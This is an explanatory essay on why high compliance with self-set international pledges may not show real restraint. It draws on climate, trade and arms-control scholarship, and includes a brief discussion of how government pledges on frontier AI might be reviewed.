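# High compliance with self-set pledges: telling real restraint from business as usual in climate, arms control and AI

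## What compliance, effect and self-set pledges mean

Governments make promises to one another about pollution, weapons, trade and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI), and they keep most of them. Scholars disagree about what this means. Agreements may change what governments do, or governments may mostly promise what they were going to do anyway. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued that most regulatory treaties require only modest departures from what states would have done without them. That argument is harder to dismiss when each government writes its own promise, as governments now do on climate change and may one day do on AI.

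In a hypothetical case, a state emits 100 units of a pollutant a year and pledges to cut this by 10 per cent within ten years. Its electricity companies have already decided to close several old power stations to save money, which will cut emissions by 12 per cent. Ten years later, the state emits 88 units a year. Reviewers record it as fully compliant because this is below its target of 90, even though the pledge had no effect.

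The reviewers measured compliance, which is conduct that matches what a commitment requires, whatever the reason for the conduct. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, uses a similar definition from the political scientist Oran Young, under which a state complies when its behaviour conforms to the prescribed behaviour. The effect of a pledge, by contrast, is the difference between what the state did and what it would have done without the pledge. A pledge can have an effect without solving the collective problem, because solving it depends on what all states emit together and on how much pollution the environment can bear.

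Let T be the target, Y the state's actual emissions and B the emissions it would have had without the pledge. The state complies if Y is no higher than T. The pledge's effect is B − Y. The problem is solved if the sum of Y over all states is no higher than some safe total. The test of compliance doesn't use B and the calculation of effect doesn't use T, so a good result on one is little evidence of a good result on the other. The table below varies the invented case, assuming for simplicity that all states are alike and that the harm stops once each emits 60 units or less.

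| What happens | Target (T) | Without the pledge (B) | Actual (Y) | Complies? | Effect (B − Y) | Problem solved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power stations close for reasons of cost | 90 | 88 | 88 | Yes | 0 | No |
| The state works towards a modest target and meets it | 90 | 100 | 90 | Yes | 10 | No |
| The state works towards a hard target and misses it | 70 | 100 | 80 | No | 20 | No |
| A cheap substitute replaces the pollutant | 50 | 55 | 55 | No | 0 | Yes |

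The largest effect in the table belongs to a state that broke its promise.

Real regimes have also combined high compliance with little effect. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total catch quotas that roughly matched what the whaling industry wanted to catch. The legal scholar Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, points out that compliance was nearly perfect and the quotas changed almost nothing. (Some of the compliance was doubtful, since the Soviet Union systematically falsified its catch data.) Compliance can also be accidental. When economic output fell in the former Soviet states, pollution fell with it, so they complied perfectly with many environmental treaties that they had done nothing to carry out. Raustiala expected them to breach the treaties once their economies recovered, unless production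 methods changed too.

A rule can have an effect even when compliance is low. Most traffic exceeds the speed limit, yet limits appear to hold speeds down. When the US state of Montana replaced its daytime limit with a duty to drive reasonably, the share of motorists driving above 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 per cent in the opening months, though most of the fast drivers came from out of state. By 2000, Los Angeles had failed for decades to meet the standards of the US Clean Air Act, but the number of days on which it exceeded the ozone limit had fallen from as many as 180 a year in the late 1980s to an estimated total of fewer than 60 in 1999. Raustiala credits the Act with some of the improvement but allows that other factors may have contributed.

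Separating problem-solving from effect is useful in practice because so many factors influence whether a complex international problem improves that analysts often cannot isolate any one treaty's contribution. Raustiala therefore uses a more modest test of a rule: whether it led to observable and desired changes in behaviour. A pledge can pass that test and still be far too small for the problem.

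### Baseline and business as usual

A counterfactual baseline, or baseline for short, is an analyst's estimate of what a state would have done without its pledge, which nobody can observe. Business as usual is the course a state would follow on its existing plans and interests, with no new commitment. Analysts often use a forecast of business as usual as their baseline, and the two may coincide when conditions are stable.

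They differ when circumstances change. Suppose forecasters in the invented case had expected existing plans to bring emissions down only to 95 units, but a recession then closed factories and cut emissions to 88. The pledge seems to have saved 7 units when measured against the old forecast, but none when measured against a baseline that allows for the recession.

A base year is different from a baseline, though the terms are easily confused. Climate targets are often percentage cuts from the emissions level of a past year, such as 1990. The percentage measures the change from that year but does not show where emissions were heading.

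The baseline also determines how demanding a pledge was. Downs and colleagues define the depth of cooperation as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it, which is B − T in the symbols above. Where no trustworthy estimate of B exists, they suggest using either the state of affairs when governments signed or a projection of the earlier yearly trend, and concede that both are crude. The choice can greatly change the measured depth, as the invented case shows. Emissions stood at 100 units at the time of the pledge, so a target of 90 has a depth of 10 by the first method. If emissions had already been falling by 1.2 units a year, the trend gives a baseline of 88 after ten years, which is 2 units below the target. Such a pledge is an example of shallow cooperation, in which states agree to commitments that require little or no departure from their existing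 course.

### How pledge-and-review works under the Paris Agreement

The best-known regime of self-set pledges is the *Paris Agreement*, which states adopted in December 2015 under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Under its design, which specialists call pledge-and-review, each state sets its own commitment, and others then review the commitment and its implementation. Each pledge is called a nationally determined contribution (NDC). The party's government writes it and chooses whether to express it as an absolute cut in emissions, a cut relative to business as usual or a set of policies. The convention's secretariat keeps the NDCs in a public registry. No international body has to approve them; the French policy institute IDDRI observes that the parties validate their commitments themselves.

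The firmest legal duties concern procedure. Under Article 4 each party must prepare, communicate and maintain successive NDCs, and must account for them. Lawyers class these as obligations of result, so a party without an NDC is in breach however hard it tried to produce one. The same article obliges parties to pursue domestic measures "with the aim of achieving the objectives" of their NDCs. *Obligations of conduct in the international law on climate change* recounts that, among early commentators, Daniel Bodansky took this provision to express an aim, while Lavanya Rajamani read it as a binding obligation of conduct, or a duty to make a proper effort.

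The International Court of Justice concluded that the duty is binding, in an advisory opinion that the United Nations published in 2025. Parties must make best efforts and adopt measures reasonably capable of achieving their NDCs, but they do not guarantee the result. A state that does this and still misses its target has broken no rule, while a state that reaches its target because of a recession, without adopting any measures, may well have broken one. Anyone who checks only whether states reached their targets would misjudge legal compliance in both cases.

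Article 4 provides that each NDC will go beyond the previous one and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition". The Court held that governments have only limited discretion over the content of their NDCs, rejecting some states' argument that content was a matter for them to decide. It held that a stringent standard of care applies and that all NDCs together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. It also accepted that the standard varies with a country's history, level of development and circumstances, and that the treaty does not prescribe precisely what counts as a progression or as the highest possible ambition. Advisory opinions do not bind states, and this one gives no reviewer the power to send back an inadequate NDC.

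The rule of progression offers only limited protection against empty pledges, because it compares each NDC with the previous one rather than with a baseline. If the state in the invented case follows its 10 per cent pledge with one of 15 per cent, the new pledge counts as a progression even if existing plans would already produce a 20 per cent cut. The requirement of highest possible ambition could in principle exclude such a pledge, but a reviewer would need to know both what the state would have done anyway and how much more it could have done.

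Parties renew their NDCs every five years. UNFCCC's *Nationally Determined Contributions Synthesis Report* (2025) says parties should submit each new one at least 9 to 12 months before the relevant annual meeting, so that others have time to study it. The United Nations Development Programme's *NDC Insights Series* reports that 128 parties submitted new-generation NDCs in 2025. Under the UNFCCC text, a government may revise its NDC between rounds only with the aim of raising its ambition.

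Review takes place at two levels. For individual parties, Article 13 requires regular emissions inventories and the information needed to track progress towards the NDC. Technical experts examine these reports, consider whether the party is implementing and achieving its NDC, and identify areas for improvement. Other governments then discuss the party's progress with it. The treaty requires the process to be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive". A separate committee promotes compliance with the agreement's provisions under similar restrictions.

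The global stocktake, first held in 2023 and repeated every five years, assesses the parties' collective progress towards the treaty's long-term goals. Governments are supposed to draw on the outcome when they write their next NDCs. C2ES's *How The Global Stocktake Informs New National Climate Plans* (2025) calls the sequence of NDC, stocktake and new NDC the Paris "ambition cycle".

The expert review checks compliance by comparing a party's conduct with its own pledge, and the stocktake deals with the collective problem. None of these articles calls for an estimate of what a party would have emitted without a pledge, so the formal review does not cover an NDC's effect.

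Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, by contrast, governments negotiated numerical targets and wrote them into the treaty for 37 industrialised and formerly communist states and the European Union. The targets averaged a cut of 5 per cent below 1990 levels over the years 2008 to 2012. Other governments had a say in a state's target before it took effect, whereas under the Paris Agreement each state sets its own target and the others see it afterwards. The Kyoto targets themselves were also binding, and the Court confirmed that a state that missed its target may have committed an internationally wrongful act. *The structure of the climate debate* (2016) presents the move from Kyoto to Paris as a retreat after 20 years of failed attempts to negotiate binding targets, and adds that a country can leave the Paris Agreement without sanction.

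### What a comparable AI regime would involve

No such regime exists for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The declarations of the AI summits from Bletchley in 2023 to New Delhi in 2026 are voluntary, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds no enforceable duties in them. If governments copied the Paris design, each would write a national AI pledge, file it in a public registry, report on it and renew it regularly. The renewal intervals would probably have to be much shorter than five years.

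Governments could make various pledges about AI. One could promise that a public institute will test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release. Another could promise to make its companies protect their model weights, the files that hold what a model has learned and that a thief would need to copy it. A pledge could also address the pace of development. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines an upper limit on the computing power that developers may use to train a model. Finke considers a negotiated agreement among the NATO members and China, but a government could also pledge such a limit on its own. Finke also assumes that signatories would have no means of halting one another's AI development, in which case the main reason to comply would be the damage a violation would do to a state's reputation.

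The distinctions drawn from pollution all apply to AI. A government that caps training runs at twice the size of anything its companies have planned will comply without effort, and the cap will have no effect. A tighter cap might slow some training runs, but the underlying risk could still grow because, as Finke notes, better data and algorithms would keep improving models under the limit.

The most visible output of such a regime would very likely be a table showing which governments had kept which pledges, partly because compliance is easier to assess than effect or the collective problem. To assess compliance, a reviewer needs the wording of the pledge and a reliable account of what happened. To assess effect, the reviewer would need to know what ministries and companies would have done without the pledge, and companies tend to keep their training plans secret. Assessing the collective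 problem would require an agreed measure of the total risk from AI, which governments do not have.

A registry also makes the results easy to count. Simmons observes that, for international rules in general, it is far from clear what the denominator of a compliance rate should be. A list of registered pledges supplies one, which makes it easy to report "18 of 20 pledges kept", although the governments under review decided what went on the list. The individual verdicts would also be less certain than they look. Simmons warns that agreements often permit a range of interpretations and that compliance is rarely a clear yes or no. If a government promised "adequate" testing before release, reviewers would have to decide what "adequate" means, and the results would show only their verdict.

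## What a high compliance rate can and cannot show

Scholars who study why states keep their agreements fall broadly into two schools. The managerial school treats a breach as a problem to solve by clarifying rules and helping governments that lack the means to comply. The enforcement school holds that states also need to expect a penalty, at least when an agreement requires a lot of them. Both accept that states mostly comply, but they disagree about whether states with a good record under today's agreements would also comply with more demanding ones.

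### The managerial view

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, set out the version of the managerial view that critics later attacked. They acknowledge that they are assuming states generally tend to comply, and they argue that nobody could verify this. In their example, Iraq respected the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia while it invaded Iran and Kuwait, and there is no obvious way to weigh one against the other in a statistic. They consider the rival assumption, that states break their word whenever it suits them, equally untestable, but prefer their own because it is more useful to people who want to improve compliance.

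They give several reasons for finding it plausible. Governments have limited time for analysis, so officials tend to follow an existing rule unless circumstances have clearly changed. International law binds states only with their consent, so they can stay out of treaties that do not suit them and bargain over the ones they join. Officials also feel obliged to obey treaties, which would explain why governments word them so carefully.

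Chayes and Chayes attribute most non-compliance to causes other than a decision to cheat. Sometimes the treaty's language is ambiguous. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main trade treaty of the time, forbade import quotas, so US trade lawyers devised an arrangement in which Japanese steelmakers "voluntarily" limited their own sales. It was unclear whether this broke the rule. Some governments lack staff, money or expertise. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half of the members had fully met its reporting duty, and most of the others were developing countries. Circumstances also change, and large economic adjustments take years, so an early check can make a state look non-compliant while it is still carrying out the treaty.

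Chayes and Chayes therefore recommend better procedures for settling disputes about what a treaty means, technical and financial help, and openness about what each state is doing. They would keep sanctions for flagrant cases, because sanctions are costly, hard to organise and may not work. The Paris Agreement's review, which must be non-punitive, takes a similar approach.

Chayes and Chayes also concede that governments that doubt the parties will comply with strict rules may refuse them and settle for a looser agreement. They think a loose agreement may be the start of more serious attention to the problem, while their critics think the looseness explains why compliance is so good.

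### The selection argument

Downs and colleagues accept most of the managerial school's description of the compliance record, but they reject the conclusion that more ambitious agreements could also do without enforcement.

Their argument begins with the fact that states choose their treaties from a practically unlimited range. States seldom work for years on an agreement they expect the parties to break constantly. If they expect enforcement to be weak, they avoid agreements that need strong enforcement or weaken the terms until it is no longer needed. The treaties that exist are therefore a biased sample, made up largely of promises that states could keep without much pressure. Compliance in that sample would be high whether states kept every kind of promise or made only easy ones, so an analyst cannot use the compliance rate to tell which is true.

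Downs and colleagues compare this mistake to that of a school-board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching do any harm. Orchestras in her district rehearse 75 per cent less than before, yet she counts about as few mistakes at their concerts as in a district without cuts. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

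The problem is probably worse when each government writes its own pledge, because other governments may have no chance to press for a harder target before it files the pledge. A government also knows its own plans better than outsiders do, so it can set a target slightly below what it expects to achieve.

The argument shows only that compliance data may mislead. Downs and colleagues acknowledge it does not show that most treaties are shallow or that enforcement matters. Both claims depend on how often states face situations where each would gain by cheating, which analysts cannot observe directly.

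### Why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement

To show how depth and enforcement might be connected, Downs and colleagues modelled two states that tax imports from each other. Both are better off if they both cut their tariffs than if neither does, but each gains in the short run by keeping its own tariff above the agreed level, whatever the other does. This is a prisoners' dilemma. Without a treaty, both states charge 100 per cent. A treaty cuts both tariffs by the same percentage.

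Let G be the benefit a state gets from the treaty in each period, compared with having no treaty. Let D be the extra benefit it could get in one period by cheating while the other state complied. Both grow as the cut becomes deeper, but D grows faster. For small cuts, the formula in the paper's appendix implies that D rises with the square of the cut, so doubling the cut quadruples D. G rises roughly in proportion to the cut, so it only about doubles.

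Each state tries to deter the other by threatening to return to the 100 per cent tariff for a certain number of periods. A state that cheats then loses G in each of those periods. Later losses weigh less than earlier ones, and the model uses a discount factor of 0.95, which means that a state values each period at 95 per cent of the one before. This corresponds to an interest rate of about 5 per cent. In the usual form of the condition, a threat of n periods deters cheating if

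D ≤ G × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ).

If the punishment lasts two periods, the sum in brackets is about 1.85, so the threat works as long as the temptation is no more than 1.85 times the benefit per period. If the punishment never ends, the sum is 19, which is the upper limit for any threat to withdraw from the treaty.

Downs and colleagues calculated that sustaining a 5 per cent tariff cut requires the threat of two periods of punishment. Even the threat of endless punishment can sustain a cut of at most 37.19 per cent. If the treaty required a larger cut, a state would gain by cheating even if the other state never cooperated again.

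These figures depend on the model's assumed discount factor and benefits, so they do not estimate how far real tariffs could fall. The link between depth and punishment holds more generally, wherever the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The cheat must lose at least as much from the punishment as it could gain by cheating, but the punishment need not resemble the offence or compensate the victim. Other states can impose it themselves without a court, for instance by withholding cooperation on another matter.

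In this model, states that can make only weak threats against one another will sign only shallow treaties and then keep them. Compliance would be excellent and punishment rare, which is the pattern the managerial school reports. Rare punishment would not show that enforcement was irrelevant, because a state whose threat succeeds never has to carry it out (Downs 1998, *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*).

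### Evidence on depth and enforcement

If the model describes real treaties, deeper ones should have stronger enforcement. Downs tested this on fifty multilateral environmental agreements from a United Nations register, all in force and signed by the United States. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or referred only to non-binding arbitration. Five contained a provision too vague to classify, such as "appropriate action". The remaining ten provided for a specific sanction or sanctioning procedure, fines, or enforcement under domestic law.

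Downs and two co-authors scored each agreement separately on depth and enforcement. The correlation between the two scores was 0.74, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. A correlation that strong would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

The measure of depth is much weaker than the correlation suggests. The researchers measured depth against the situation at signing, so an agreement's score includes every later change in behaviour, whatever caused it.

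The depth score also measures what changed, rather than what the agreement demanded. Depth and enforcement may therefore be correlated because states attached strong enforcement to their most demanding agreements, as Downs supposes, or because agreements were equally demanding on paper and those with stronger enforcement achieved more. Either explanation would count against the view that enforcement is irrelevant, but only the first supports the claim that states avoid deep commitments when enforcement is weak. The sample includes only environmental agreements that one powerful state signed, and the enforcement score covers only formal provisions. Downs calls the depth measure crude and asks readers to treat the data with scepticism.

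Trade agreements show a similar pattern. In the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the World Trade Organization, governments lowered many trade barriers and also strengthened enforcement. Under GATT, a state that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members had used formal sanctions only once. The new rules removed the veto and made permission to retaliate automatic unless the offending state changed its practice or paid compensation. Downs and colleagues believe governments would not have agreed to the deeper commitments without these changes. *The Depth of Cooperation and Institutional Strength*, a study of regional trade agreements, also found strong evidence that deeper agreements lead states to create stronger enforcement institutions.

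Several ambitious agreements with weak enforcement have poor compliance records. States often broke the rules of eleven international fisheries commissions, because governments saw little point in making their own fishermen obey limits that others would ignore. The United States broke GATT rules by restricting sugar imports, as did Japan by restricting imports of beef and citrus fruit. Downs and colleagues attribute breaches of this kind mainly to pressure from domestic industries, and say that few of the governments claimed to have misunderstood the rules. But they chose these examples, like their arms control cases, to challenge the managerial school, so the examples cannot show how common such breaches are.

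Unclear wording and a government's lack of capacity may themselves be partly deliberate. Downs notes that negotiators sometimes leave a term vague because they cannot agree on a precise one, and that governments decide how much money and staff to devote to oversight. A government that writes its own pledge has even more freedom to word it vaguely.

A later research synthesis, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, reports that the exceptions were trade and financial laws and treaties with enforcement mechanisms. This fits what the enforcement school expects, but it does not show that the unsuccessful treaties were shallow, because some may have demanded a great deal from states that then ignored them.

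A direct test would compare compliance with equally deep agreements, some enforced and some not. Downs doubts that this is feasible on any substantial scale, because states usually attach enforcement provisions to deep agreements. The shortage of unenforced cases is what we would expect if the selection argument is right, but it also makes it hard to tell whether enforcement improves compliance with deep agreements.

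### How much a kept pledge reveals

A good record can be evidence that the pledges were shallow, but the strength of that evidence depends on how much more often governments keep shallow pledges than deep ones. There are no reliable figures for this, so the numbers below are invented.

Suppose governments keep 98 per cent of shallow pledges and 70 per cent of deep ones, and an analyst starts out thinking a pledge is equally likely to be either. Out of 100 pledges of each kind, governments would keep 168, of which 98, or 58 per cent, would be shallow. Learning that a government kept a pledge therefore raises the analyst's estimate of the chance that the pledge is shallow only from 50 to 58 per cent.

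A long record could in principle be far more informative. Suppose the analyst wants to know whether twenty pledges are all shallow or all deep. Each kept pledge multiplies the odds that they are shallow by 0.98/0.70, or 1.4. If the outcomes are independent, twenty kept pledges multiply the odds by 1.4²⁰, or about 837. Each broken pledge divides the odds by 0.30/0.02, or 15.

| Pledges kept out of 20 | Odds, starting from even |
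|---|---|
| 20 | About 837 to 1 that the pledges are shallow |
| 19 | About 40 to 1 that they are shallow |
| 18 | About 2 to 1 that they are shallow |
| 17 | About 11 to 1 that they are deep |

On these numbers, keeping 18 of 20 pledges is weak evidence that the pledges were shallow, even though it would look impressive in a published scorecard. Only a perfect or nearly perfect record supports a firm conclusion that they were, and one lenient verdict by a reviewer could greatly change the result.

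The calculation also makes the doubtful assumption that, once the analyst knows whether the pledges are shallow or deep, the outcome of one gives no further information about the others. A recession or a fall in the price of solar panels could help many governments to meet demanding climate targets. Several pledges may come from the same government and depend on the same ministry. Reviewers who read vague wording generously in one case will probably do so in the next. If one common cause decided all twenty outcomes, twenty kept pledges would provide no more evidence than one, and the estimate would fall back to 58 per cent. If the twenty were equivalent to five independent pledges, the odds would be about 5 to 1.

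A real registry probably contains both shallow and deep pledges, so an analyst who concluded that most were shallow would still not know which ones.

The analyst's starting estimate can matter more than the compliance record. An analyst who finds the selection argument persuasive might start by assuming that nine in ten self-set pledges are shallow. One kept pledge would raise that estimate only from 90 to about 93 per cent, so nearly all of the analyst's confidence would come from reasoning about how governments choose their pledges.

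### Where the inference fails

States sometimes keep deep commitments almost as reliably as shallow ones, and in those cases a high compliance rate is hardly any evidence of depth.

In a coordination problem, states need a common rule more than they need any particular version of it. Downs's examples are rules for bank transfers between countries, emergencies at sea and notifying others of a nuclear accident. States may argue about which rule to adopt, but once they have one, none gains by departing from it alone. Suppose two countries' ships use different radio frequencies for distress calls, and the governments agree on a single frequency. Both may have to replace equipment they would otherwise have kept, so the agreement changes what they do. Compliance should still be close to perfect without any threat of punishment.

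Effective enforcement can also produce high compliance. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but inspectors found this hard to monitor and discharges remained far above the limit. In 1978 governments adopted a rule that new tankers must have separate ballast tanks, which keep oil out of the water that ships carry for stability. The tanks were expensive, yet Chayes and Chayes report compliance of close to 100 per cent. They emphasise that shipping authorities could easily check for the tanks, while Downs and colleagues emphasise that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. On either explanation, the near-perfect compliance did not mean that the rule was shallow.

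The European Union (EU) may be a broader example. *Paths to Compliance* (2002) argues that enforcement and management work best together, and that the EU is highly successful in combating violations because it combines them. In the invented example, if good enforcement raised the share of deep pledges that governments keep from 70 to 95 per cent, twenty independent kept pledges would give odds of less than 2 to 1 that the pledges were shallow. Analysts have less reason to expect such an increase for self-set pledges under a non-punitive review, unless governments also write the pledges into domestic laws that courts will enforce.

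An agreement may also change what states want. Chayes and Chayes describe treaty-making as a process in which governments discover and revise their interests, because ministries must argue with one another and then with foreign governments, often for years. By the time the treaty takes effect, a government may comply willingly and with little political difficulty. An observer might then conclude that it would have acted the same way without the treaty, even though it would not have wanted to. Its behavior should be compared with what it would have wanted without the negotiations, which is even harder to estimate than what it would have done under its existing plans.

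Downs and colleagues agree that preferences change, and argue that new technology, changed prices, domestic political change and new ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. But many of these changes begin outside the agreement. For example, a group of European governments banned oil-based fluids for drilling new oil and gas wells after the development of water-based substitutes had made the ban much easier to accept. The agreement deserves credit for the substitutes only if it helped bring them about.

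Downs also compared two ways of designing an agreement. Fourteen of the fifty environmental agreements followed the advice of scholars who hope to change states' preferences through participation. They admitted nearly everyone, began with soft obligations, required near-unanimity and avoided coercion. The Paris Agreement is designed in much the same way. Seven others began with a smaller group and much stronger enforcement, and admitted more states later. The median agreement in the second group was 53 per cent deeper, while nearly a third of the first group appeared to have achieved nothing. The comparison covers only 21 agreements and relies on the same crude measure of depth, so some of the soft agreements may have changed what their members wanted.

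## Estimating what states would have done without an agreement

Downs measured environmental agreements against the situation at signing, which counts every later change as an effect of the agreement. Other analysts project the trend from before the agreement, model what self-interested governments would do, compare members with non-members, or ask experts to reconstruct what would have happened without the agreement.

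Researchers have tried most of these methods on the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, so it is a good case for comparing how much their estimates differ. Its parties promised to cut their emissions of sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993.

### The situation at signing and the earlier trend

Using the status quo as a baseline requires only two measurements, one from before the agreement and one from after it. Helm and Sprinz (1999) report that sulphur emissions across 25 European countries fell by 49 per cent between 1980 and 1993. Measuring against 1980 may overstate the protocol's success, because communist economies collapsed during those years. Helm and Sprinz warn that the collapse alone could conceivably explain nearly all of the fall in Eastern Europe.

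The status quo baseline can also understate what a government has achieved. If a growing economy would have doubled its emissions, a government that holds them steady has achieved a lot, but the baseline shows no effect. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal note in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* that the status quo is a better baseline over shorter periods. However, an agreement can achieve little in a very short period.

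Projecting the earlier trend forward accounts for change that was already under way. It requires a long run of comparable data and a date from which the agreement could have begun to work. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to the convention that governments adopted in 2003 to reduce smoking. It uses cigarette consumption figures from 1970 to 2015 for 71 countries that account for over 95 per cent of the world's cigarette consumption. Global consumption per adult had been falling since about 1985, so a comparison with 2003 alone would have overstated the convention's effect. The researchers tested whether the decline sped up after 2003 and found no significant change.

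For a second baseline, they used data up to 2003 to estimate how consumption varied with a country's economy, political system, tobacco industry and level of human development, then forecast later consumption from those relationships. They again found no global effect, but the results differed by region. Adults in high-income and European countries smoked over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than forecast, while those in poorer and Asian countries smoked over 500 more. Perhaps the convention worked only in rich countries. The researchers also raise the possibility that strict rules there pushed tobacco companies towards poorer markets. Both differences may instead be unrelated to the convention.

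Extending a past trend gives a wrong estimate if the causes of the trend change. If governments make the cheapest cuts first, progress would have slowed without an agreement, and an analyst who extends the old trend will underestimate the agreement's effect. Governments may also change their policies during negotiations, which makes part of the agreement's effect look like an earlier trend. Hoffman and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis from 1999, when negotiations began, and from the year the convention became binding on each country, and the results barely changed. The starting date is harder to determine for a self-set pledge, because a government can adopt a policy first and write the pledge around it later.

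### Modelling self-interest

An analyst can also try to work out what each government would have chosen for its own benefit, rather than extend past trends. Helm and Sprinz describe this approach for air pollution, much of which drifts across borders. Let c be the cost to a state of cutting one more unit of emissions, h the damage that unit does at home, and f the damage it does abroad. A self-interested state keeps cutting until c = h, but the best outcome for all the states together requires it to continue until c = h + f.

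Suppose cutting the first unit of emissions costs a state €1, the second €2 and so on, and each unit emitted does €4 of damage at home and €6 abroad. The state will cut 4 units on its own, though a cut of 10 would be best for the group. A treaty that required a cut of 4 units would have perfect compliance but no depth, because the state would have made that cut anyway.

Economists using such baselines have been sceptical of even celebrated treaties. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good*, studied national cuts in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer, between 1986 and 1989. The Montreal Protocol's limits did not apply for most of that period. The pattern of cuts fitted a model in which each government pursued its own interest, so the protocol may largely have formalised cuts that governments were already prepared to make.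 This finding covers only the early cuts, and governments later strengthened the protocol until it required a complete phase-out.

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett cites a US government estimate of the Montreal Protocol's value to the United States. Carrying it out alone would have cost the country about $21 billion and brought a net gain of roughly $1.3 trillion, mostly from fewer skin cancers. If every country took part, the US net gain would be about $3.6 trillion. On these figures, the United States would have made its cuts without a treaty. Barrett nevertheless credits the protocol with changing what other states did, because it restricted CFC trade between members and states that stayed outside.

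*Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?* (Aakvik and Tjøtta, 2007) reports that most of the economic literature concludes that environmental agreements add little to what states would have chosen without them. One work it cites is Finus and Tjøtta's simulation of the 1994 Oslo Protocol, which succeeded the Helsinki Protocol and set each party's emission ceilings for 2000, 2005 and 2010.

These models require figures for what cuts cost, how pollution moves and how much damage it does, and the damage is the hardest to value. A good fit is also weaker evidence than it seems, because different causes could produce the same data. Rich states might make the largest cuts because they gain most from clean air, or because a treaty puts more pressure on them.

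### Comparing members with non-members

An analyst can use the observed behaviour of non-members as a baseline. If members cut their emissions by 30 per cent and non-members cut theirs by 20 per cent over the same years, the analyst estimates that members would have cut 20 per cent anyway and attributes the other 10 points to the agreement. Recessions and new technologies that affect both groups equally do not distort the comparison. The method requires data on both groups from before and after the agreement, and it assumes that their emissions would have changed at the same rate without it.

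States choose whether to join, so that assumption is often wrong. Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, criticised earlier studies of the Helsinki Protocol for ignoring this choice. After accounting for it, they found no significant effect of the protocol on sulphur emissions.

Aakvik and Tjøtta tried again with data for 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002. They studied percentage changes in emissions instead of absolute amounts, and allowed for income, population and the end of communism. At first, the Helsinki Protocol appeared to cut its parties' emissions by an extra 6.2 per cent a year, and the Oslo Protocol by an extra 9.3 per cent. When they gave each country its own underlying trend, the estimates fell to 3.1 and 4.0 per cent. Half of the Helsinki Protocol's apparent effect, and more than half of the Oslo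 Protocol's, was a selection effect, caused by differences between countries that existed whether or not they joined.

To test whether chance could explain the rest, Aakvik and Tjøtta invented 1,000 sets of protocols, assigned countries to them at random and estimated their "effects". They did this in four ways. In three of them, chance seldom produced effects as large as those estimated for the real protocols. In the fourth, which copied the timing of the real protocols most closely, it did so too often to be ruled out as an explanation. They concluded that the evidence did not settle whether the real protocols had worked.

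An extra cut of 3.1 per cent a year from 1986 to 1993 would leave emissions about 22 per cent below the baseline, but the ordinary margin of error runs from about 44 per cent below to 8 per cent above. A more recent analysis also found that the parties' sulphur emissions were 22 per cent lower ten years after the protocol than those of a weighted mix of other countries built to resemble them. It found reductions of 18 per cent for a protocol on nitrogen oxides and 20 per cent for one on volatile organic compounds.

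An agreement may also influence states that never join it, which makes them a poor comparison. Helm and Sprinz cite political scientist Thomas Gehring's finding that the Helsinki Protocol prompted domestic pressure for cleaner air in Britain, Spain and Poland, none of which had signed it. If he is right, comparing members with non-members understates the protocol's effect. The same comparison overstates the effect if polluting industries move from members to non-members.

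### Whether treaties constrain states or screen them

Simmons listed selection bias among the obstacles to research on compliance in her 1998 review, and her later work became the best-known example of the problem. In *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), she studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) charter. Governments that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports. Those that have not accepted it may keep existing restrictions. Simmons found that governments were less likely to restrict payments after accepting the article, and concluded that the legal commitment constrained them.

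Jana von Stein offered another explanation in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005). The IMF encouraged governments to accept Article VIII after they had removed their restrictions and seemed able to manage without them. Acceptance would then show which governments were already likely to comply, without making them more likely to do so. When von Stein estimated the decision to accept and the later conduct together, allowing for unmeasured factors, such as political will, that might affect both, little of the constraining effect remained.

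Simmons and Hopkins replied the same year in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They matched governments that had accepted the article with governments that had not but were about equally likely to, given their measured circumstances. The governments that had accepted still restricted payments less often, so Simmons and Hopkins maintained that the treaty constrained them.

The disagreement is about differences between governments that nobody measured. Suppose two governments have the same growth rate and the same currency reserves, but only one is determined to keep payments free of restrictions. Matching would treat them as equivalent, and if the determined one signs, the researcher will credit the treaty with the effect of that determination. Von Stein's method addresses this problem directly, but it infers the hidden factor from assumptions about its statistical form,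 and different assumptions can give different answers. The exchange left both readings open for Article VIII, but it established that a simple comparison of signatories with non-signatories cannot show that a treaty constrains anyone.

Under pledge-and-review, almost every state may join, and governments choose what to promise rather than whether to take part. Dimitrov, Hovi and colleagues report in *Institutional and environmental effectiveness* that 184 parties had ratified the Paris Agreement by January 2019, which leaves very few non-members for comparison. An analyst might instead compare states that made demanding pledges with states that made easy ones, but the governments most willing to act would probably also have pledged the most, so this comparison would have the same bias.

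### Asking experts to reconstruct the case

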